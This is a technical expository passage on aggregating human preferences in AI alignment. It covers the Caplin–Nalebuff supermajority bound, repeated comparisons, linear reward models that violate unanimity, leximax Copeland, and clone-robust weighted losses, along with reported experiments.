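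Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1991 that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win more than about 64% of the vote against the mean of the raters' ideal points. Their theorem assumes that raters prefer positions nearer their own ideal points and that the distribution of ideal points is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Such a distribution has a single peak, no gaps, and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over a convex region are both log-concave.

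The theorem follows from dividing the raters with a flat boundary halfway between the mean and an alternative. Raters who prefer the alternative are on its side of the boundary. If the distribution is log-concave, the side containing the mean has at least $1/e$ of the population, or about 36.8%, so the alternative can win at most 63.2%, however many behaviour dimensions there are. An exponential distribution along one dimension can come arbitrarily close to this limit, because 63.2% of the raters are below the mean and nearly all of them would prefer a position slightly below it. In a symmetrical distribution such as the normal, no alternative wins a majority.

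Under these conditions, aiming for the mean maximises average benefit, as measured by squared distance, and no more than about 64% of raters will prefer any given alternative. A developer who wants to respect majorities could use the mean as the default and replace it only when at least 64% of raters agree on a change.

The conditions matter a lot in the painkiller example, where the three separate groups are not log-concave and 75% of raters prefer (1.4, 0) to the mean. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't extend to the best response on a limited list, since 65% prefer x to y. If loss is plain distance, the best position is about (0.3, 0.2), quite far from the mean.

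### Asking raters for more

Asking raters the same question more than once can reveal how strong their preferences are. Suppose that half of a population strongly prefers a to b and the other half strongly prefers b to a. One comparison per rater gives an even split, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if each rater answers twice and $\eta$ is 4.6, the two answers agree 98% of the time in the divided population and only 50% of the time in the indifferent one.

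This difference matters to developers who want to avoid dividing raters. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the raters 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first. Under the structural assumptions above, developers can learn how common each type of rater is from two comparisons per rater, and could then optimise average utility, Nash welfare or any other measure.

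The result depends partly on those assumptions. In the 19–81 example, asking each rater twice about a and b still wouldn't show which response has the strongly committed minority, because 31% of raters would choose a both times and 31% would choose b both times. Asking a third time would show it, since 23% would choose a every time and 19% would choose b every time. Repeating the question also assumes that raters judge afresh each time, but people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it. Asking about different pairs avoids that problem, though developers then need to assume how utilities for different responses are related.

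Response times are easier to collect. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes over a comparison can show how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not. People often take longer over a close decision, so group B would probably hesitate more between x and z than between x and y. But raters also take longer when a response is long or they are distracted, so developers would have to separate out these effects before treating speed as a sign of strong preference.

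Information about users can help even if each rater makes only one comparison. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a system that knows some of the groups each user belongs to, for example from account settings, and can vary its answers by group. NLHF's guarantee covers only the whole population, so a particular group may do much worse. The paper's method achieves the bound $D(\eta)$ for every named group at once, even when groups overlap, given enough data from the smallest group.

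The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. When almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the painkiller example, giving each group its own favourite would reduce the average distance to 1.35, from 2.34, the lowest possible with a single response.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The simulated comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model that the theory assumes, so real choices might give a smaller improvement. Developers must also name the groups before training, and a minority they overlook gets no guarantee of its own.

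## Which guarantees survive in a trained model

Most of the theorems about Borda and Copeland rewards assume a reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. A real reward model has limited flexibility, so changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. The theorems also take the set of compared responses as given, although a language model may produce ten versions of one answer and only one of another. Either problem can make the theorems' guarantees fail in a trained model.

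### When the reward is a weighted sum

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple kind of limited reward. Each response $a$ has a list of numerical features $\phi(a)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a)=\sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(a).$$

Training chooses only the weights $\theta$. Developers commonly build reward models in a similar way, by replacing the last layer of a language model and fitting the new layer with the model's internal representation of a response as the features. They often train the representation too, so the linear model is a simplification. Ge and colleagues also assume that, for each rater, some set of weights reproduces that rater's ranking. They call the resulting theory linear social choice.

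The restriction makes no difference to x, y and z in the painkiller example, because two weights can produce any reward gaps between three responses that don't lie on one line. It can matter with four responses. Suppose a user asks a risky question and the model produces a full answer, a partial answer, a bare refusal and a refusal that refers the user to an expert. Two thirds of raters rank the responses by helpfulness and one third rank them by harmlessness. The last column shows the rewards from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with one weight for each feature, shifted so that the bare refusal gets zero.

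| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Partial answer | 1 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Refusal with referral | 0.1 | 5.1 | −0.05 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 5 | 0.00 |

The referral makes a refusal slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless, so every rater prefers the refusal that includes it. The fitted reward still ranks that refusal last because its weights on helpfulness (−0.12) and harmlessness (−0.41) are both negative, even though no rater wants less of either.

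This happens because the loss depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their order. Raters agreed unanimously on the two refusals but split two to one on the other five pairs, and the ideal gap for each of those five is 0.69. A reward based on helpfulness alone would make the gap between the full and partial answers nine times the gap between the partial answer and the bare refusal. The negative weights make those gaps 0.52 and 0.28, which fits the votes better. Compared with the best weights that don't put the bare refusal above the referral, the negative weights reduce the loss on the five disputed pairs by 0.041 and raise it on the unanimous pair by only 0.027.

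The fit also fails to reproduce the majority ranking, although a positive weight on helpfulness alone would do so, because the two thirds of raters who care about helpfulness determine every majority. With unrestricted scores, the Borda theorem would at least have guaranteed that the fit respected unanimous preferences.

### Why other convex losses fail too

Ge and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for some set of responses and raters under any convex loss that never decreases as the reward gap moves further in the wrong direction and that can fall below its value at a gap of zero. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet these conditions.

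The proof starts with three responses whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order and everyone else ranks them in reverse. Widening a gap reduces the majority's part of the loss but increases the minority's, so for a suitable split the best gaps are positive and finite. Convexity then implies that putting the middle response halfway between the other two is at least as good as putting it anywhere else. Weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ do this only if

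$$\theta_1+\theta_2=\tfrac12\,(2\theta_1+\theta_2),$$

which means that $\theta_2=0$. The best reward therefore uses the first feature and ignores the second. (Some convex losses have several equally good fits, and the proof covers these as well.)

We next add a near-copy of each response. The copy of the bottom response has features $(-\varepsilon,\delta\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small positive numbers. The minority dislikes the first feature, so it prefers the copy to the original. The majority also prefers the copy if it cares enough about the second feature. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the total loss approaches a multiple of the three-response loss plus a constant, so the best weights stay close to those for the original three responses. Those weights give the copy a lower reward than the original, although everyone prefers the copy.

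The published proof has a small error. It assigns weights of (1, 1) to the majority, but with those weights the majority would prefer the original. Changing the weights to $(1, 2/\delta)$ fixes the error and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

When raters disagree, the loss discourages large reward gaps in the disputed directions, which limits the size of the weights. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this limit to a budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve large feature differences. The paper also shows that an explicit limit on the weights can cause the same problem with only one rater. Suppose a rater's weights are (0.5, 1) and the responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater slightly prefers the third response to the second. If training must choose weights of length one, it chooses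 about (1.00, 0.06) and ranks the third response below the second.

### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to majority verdicts, as in Copeland RLHF, reproduces the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can express it. But the reward can still violate unanimity, as can every other linear method that uses only the direction of each majority. Their proof constructs a majority ranking that no weights can reproduce. Whatever ranking the method returns instead, some group of raters with the same majorities would unanimously reject part of it. Majority verdicts don't show which preferences are unanimous, so a method that uses only those verdicts can't avoid this.

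Their own method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), adds this information. It first requires the reward to respect every unanimous preference. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining responses that some permitted set of weights can place there and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. In the example with the refusals, the Copeland order is the full answer, the partial answer, the refusal with a referral and the bare refusal. A weight on helpfulness produces this order, so LCPO returns it.

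LCPO satisfies unanimity and reproduces the majority ranking whenever the weights can express it. If most raters rank the same response first, LCPO also ranks it first. If raters move the winning response higher in their rankings, it stays first.

However, LCPO is not separable, which means it can produce the same ranking for each of two groups of raters but a different one for the groups combined. A linear version of Kemeny's rule is separable but violates unanimity, and it stops being separable if it is required to respect unanimous preferences. Voting rules can therefore lose properties they usually have when they must choose from a restricted set of rankings.

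Checking whether a response can take a given position requires solving a linear program, so ranking nine responses requires solving at most 45. The number grows with the square of the number of responses, which adds up to a lot of computation when one reward model must rank responses to thousands of prompts. Developers don't need complete rankings from each rater, but they do need to know which response in every pair the majority prefers and whether that preference is unanimous. With only a few raters per pair, many preferences will look unanimous when they are not.

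LCPO also returns nothing if no weights can satisfy all the unanimous preferences at once. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, handle such cases by adding a correction $\varepsilon_a$ to each response's reward:

$$r(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a)+\varepsilon_a.$$

A single linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference left after breaking any cycles. A Condorcet winner always ranks first. However, corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so new responses are scored by the weighted sum alone, which may violate the same preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for comparisons that the weighted sum gets wrong, which reduces these violations but cannot always eliminate them.

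### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a more flexible function doesn't solve the problem in general. For polynomials of degree $d$ in two features, they construct $d(d+1)+2$ responses for which the best-fitting polynomial violates a unanimous preference. A quadratic reward can fail with 8 responses, and a polynomial of degree 10 with 112.

As in the refusal example, two groups of raters each care about one feature, and they agree on only one pair of responses. The responses are placed so that the best-fitting reward is very close to the negative sum of the two features. This reward falls as either feature rises, and it reverses the one preference that all raters share. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on the weights. They conjecture that it extends to deeper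 networks and transformers.

For any fixed level of flexibility, some set of responses causes a failure. But if the set of responses is fixed first and their features are distinct, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response any score, so the unrestricted theorems apply. The results therefore show that flexibility alone cannot rule out violations of unanimity when the number of possible responses has no limit. They don't show that large reward models violate unanimity often.

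Large groups of raters also rarely agree about everything in a comparison. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the voters are principles instead of people, as in constitutional AI, where developers write principles to guide judgments about responses. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response may well be better on all three, and a reward that ranked it lower would be hard to defend under any weighting of them. The linear assumption is also more plausible here, because some research suggests that language models represent certain concepts approximately as directions in their feature space.

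### Balanced comparisons

Developers can also change the data. When raters' preferences are linear, a comparison between $a$ and $b$ depends only on the difference $\phi(a)-\phi(b)$. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if these differences all have the same length and cover all directions evenly. The result applies to a broad class of convex losses and requires at least two raters with different preferences.

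With such balanced data, each rater's loss depends only on the length of the fitted reward's weight vector and its angle to that rater's own weights. If the fitted reward violated a unanimous preference, its weight vector could be rotated toward the unanimously preferred direction so as to reduce its angle to every rater's weights without changing its length. This would reduce every rater's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best.

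In the refusal example, the full answer and the bare refusal are 11.2 units apart, while the two refusals are only 0.14 apart. Rescaling every difference to length one before computing the loss puts the referral back above the bare refusal. In general, the directions must also be balanced. Balanced directions alone are not enough, since Hollender and Kraiczy give a case where unanimity fails with evenly spread directions but unequal lengths.

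The revised version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that uniform coverage restores the guarantee for unanimity, although the conference abstract describes it as restoring the guarantees in general. The revised paper shows that a majority ranking can still fail to appear in the fitted reward, but questions whether this is a fault. If 51% of raters want one direction and 49% another, respecting every majority means following the 51% completely, whereas the fitted reward falls between the two.

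Covering all directions evenly would be difficult with real responses. Developers can easily rescale vector lengths, but filling in missing directions may require reweighting the data or collecting new comparisons. It is also unclear whether every direction in a model's feature space should be covered equally, since many may correspond to differences that no user would notice.

### What finer features can and cannot fix

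Features can also limit a reward by failing to distinguish two responses. Dong and colleagues separate this problem from the problem of majority cycles. Let $p$ be the true share preferring one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average share among all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The expected loss above the lowest possible value is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

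where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The first term measures what the features fail to distinguish, and the second measures how far the remaining shares are from fitting any set of scores.

In the painkiller example, features that can't distinguish x from y give a total error of 0.174 over the three pairs, all of it in the first term. Using features that distinguish all three responses eliminates that error but introduces almost as much in the second term, for a total of 0.173.

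This is the representation–rationalizability tradeoff. If finer features include all the information in the coarser ones, a reward can ignore the additions, so the lowest achievable total error cannot rise. The tradeoff is therefore not a reason to prefer coarser features, and something else, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the rewards, must explain the experiments in which an intermediate number of dimensions did best. Dong and colleagues' lower bound applies to rewards whose gaps stay within certain limits.

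They prove a similar decomposition for DPO. They also consider repeated training, in which developers update the features and the reward together and high-reward responses become more common in the next round of data. Neither source of error is guaranteed to shrink from round to round, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward. Training the features along with the reward therefore doesn't automatically resolve the conflict between raters.

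### Adding a copy of a response

Duplicates cause trouble even when the reward can give any score to any response. Suppose the painkiller model produces an exact copy of x, called x′, and raters split evenly between the two. Every other share stays the same, so the Borda sums become

- x and x′: 0.65 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.55 each
- y: 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.45
- z: 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 1.45

Response x now has the highest score, although y led before and nobody's preferences have changed. Adding more copies removes x's lead. With two copies, x and z tie at 2.05, and with three, z leads 2.65 to 2.55, because each copy gives z another opponent it beats.

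Under Copeland's rule, adding a single copy of x makes z win. z beats both x and its copy, for a score of 2. x beats y, loses to z and ties with its copy, for a score of 1.5, while y beats only z, for a score of 1. The fitted rewards are 0.53 for z, zero for x and its copy, and −0.53 for y. If the four responses start out equally likely, a policy trained with β = 10 produces z about 99% of the time. Without the copy, the same rule leaves the base model's proportions unchanged.

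The maximal lottery treats x and its copy x′ as one response. Their combined probability replaces the probability of x in the equations that determine the lottery, which are otherwise unchanged. The solution still gives y 20% and z 30%, and x and x′ share the remaining 50% in any proportion. The yolk's centre also stays at (1, 1), and x and x′ are each 1 unit from it.

| Rule | Original three responses | After adding a copy of x |
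|---|---|---|
| Borda | y first | x and its copy first |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | z first |
| Minimax | x first | x and its copy first |
| Kemeny | x first | x and its copy first |
| Maximal lottery | x 50%, y 20%, z 30% | x and its copy 50%, y 20%, z 30% |
| Population-proportional alignment | x 40%, y 35%, z 25% | x and its copy 57%, y 25%, z 18% |
| Nearest to the yolk's centre | x | x and its copy |
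| Nearest to the coordinate-wise median | x | x and its copy |

Kemeny's rule survives this test by luck. With two extra copies of x, the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments puts z first.

### Near-copies and the weighted loss

Developers can delete exact copies, but language models usually produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can disturb the maximal lottery however similar they are. If 51% of raters prefer x′ to x and the other shares stay the same, x′ gets the whole 50% and x gets nothing. This is harmless if the two say the same thing, since users still get that answer half the time. Near-copies matter more when a majority is narrow. If y beats x by 51 to 49 and there are no other responses, the lottery always picks y. If another 2% of raters preferred a reworded x to y, the reworded version would get all the probability.

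Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, want a near-copy of a response to get almost the same reward as the original, and all existing rewards to stay almost the same when developers add it. The standard fit fails this requirement because it ranks responses by Borda score, which counts each near-copy as another opponent.

Their solution gives less weight to responses in crowded parts of the response space. Imagine drawing a point at random from that space and finding the nearest response in the data. The weight $w(a)$ is the probability that this response is $a$. The loss becomes

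$$-\sum_{a\neq b}w(a)\,w(b)\,p(a,b)\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large rewards. The proof of the Borda theorem carries over, and the fitted reward ranks responses by their weighted average support, $\sum_b w(b)\,p(a,b)$, with a comparison of a response with itself counting as a tie.

Suppose x, y and z each have a weight of one third. Adding an exact copy of x splits x's weight, so x and its copy get one sixth each. The weighted scores of x and y stay at 0.517 and 0.533, so y still comes first. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the rewards change as little as desired if the copy is close enough, provided that vote shares change gradually across the space.

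The method solves the problem of counting duplicates, but it requires developers to choose a geometry for the response space. Suppose the space covers caution from 0 to 4 and detail from 0 to 3. With ordinary distances, the weights are 0.14 for x, 0.44 for y and 0.42 for z, and y leads x by 0.58 to 0.52. If the space instead ends at a detail level of 2.4, the level of the most detailed response, z's weight falls to 0.28 and x leads y by 0.55 to 0.54. The developers' choice of how much empty space to include changes the winner, even though the responses and raters stay the same.

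Halpern and colleagues also emphasise that the guarantee depends on the features, the distance and the reference space. For example, a feature space might put "it is safe to combine these" close to "it is not safe to combine these" because the sentences share most of their words. The weighted loss would treat them partly as duplicates, although raters would judge them very differently. A distance that reflects meaning would help, but someone would still have to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as duplicates.

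Strong optimisation can also magnify small changes that remain in the reward. If a near-copy changes the gap between two responses' rewards by 0.05, their relative probability changes by a factor of 12 at β = 50.

### Comparisons of trained models

No published experiment appears to train language models under all the main rules on the same human comparisons, and existing tests cover only two or three at a time. The colour experiment compared ordinary RLHF with training toward a maximal lottery, Pásztor and colleagues compared a reward-based method with Nash-MD and Stackelberg learning, and Kim and colleagues compared proportional training with DPO. None of these tests included Copeland rewards or a central point, or measured how often the trained model agreed with the majority and unanimous preferences of real raters.

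Procaccia and colleagues compared the standard and weighted losses by training neural reward models on answers to one prompt. Language models wrote and annotated the answers. The researchers fitted each kind of reward to two datasets, one with additional near-copies. The copies affected the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one, as the theory predicts. This is a narrow test, with one prompt and artificial annotators, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on either reward.

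Nasipuri and colleagues used real people's rankings from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. Each of the 2,710 cases has five people's rankings of four statements. In each trial, the researchers selected 500 cases, represented every statement by 768 features, and fitted linear rewards with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and with their own methods. The table shows the share of preferences that each reward reversed, after some majority preferences were removed to break cycles.

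| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| Smallest correction | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Correction with a penalty for errors | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The Bradley–Terry row shows that a linear reward can reverse unanimous preferences on real data as well as in constructed examples, though it reversed only about one unanimous pair in 45. Some of the reversed majority preferences are less surprising, because a Bradley–Terry reward follows average support and would contradict some majorities even with unrestricted scores.

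The large advantage of the new methods is harder to interpret, because the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting. Three comparisons between neighbours fix a ranking of four statements, so getting 500 rankings right requires about 1,500 correct comparisons. A reward with 768 adjustable weights can memorise many of these. Counting reversals on the more than 2,200 cases left unused in each trial would show whether the methods also respect the preferences of people whose rankings were not used for fitting.
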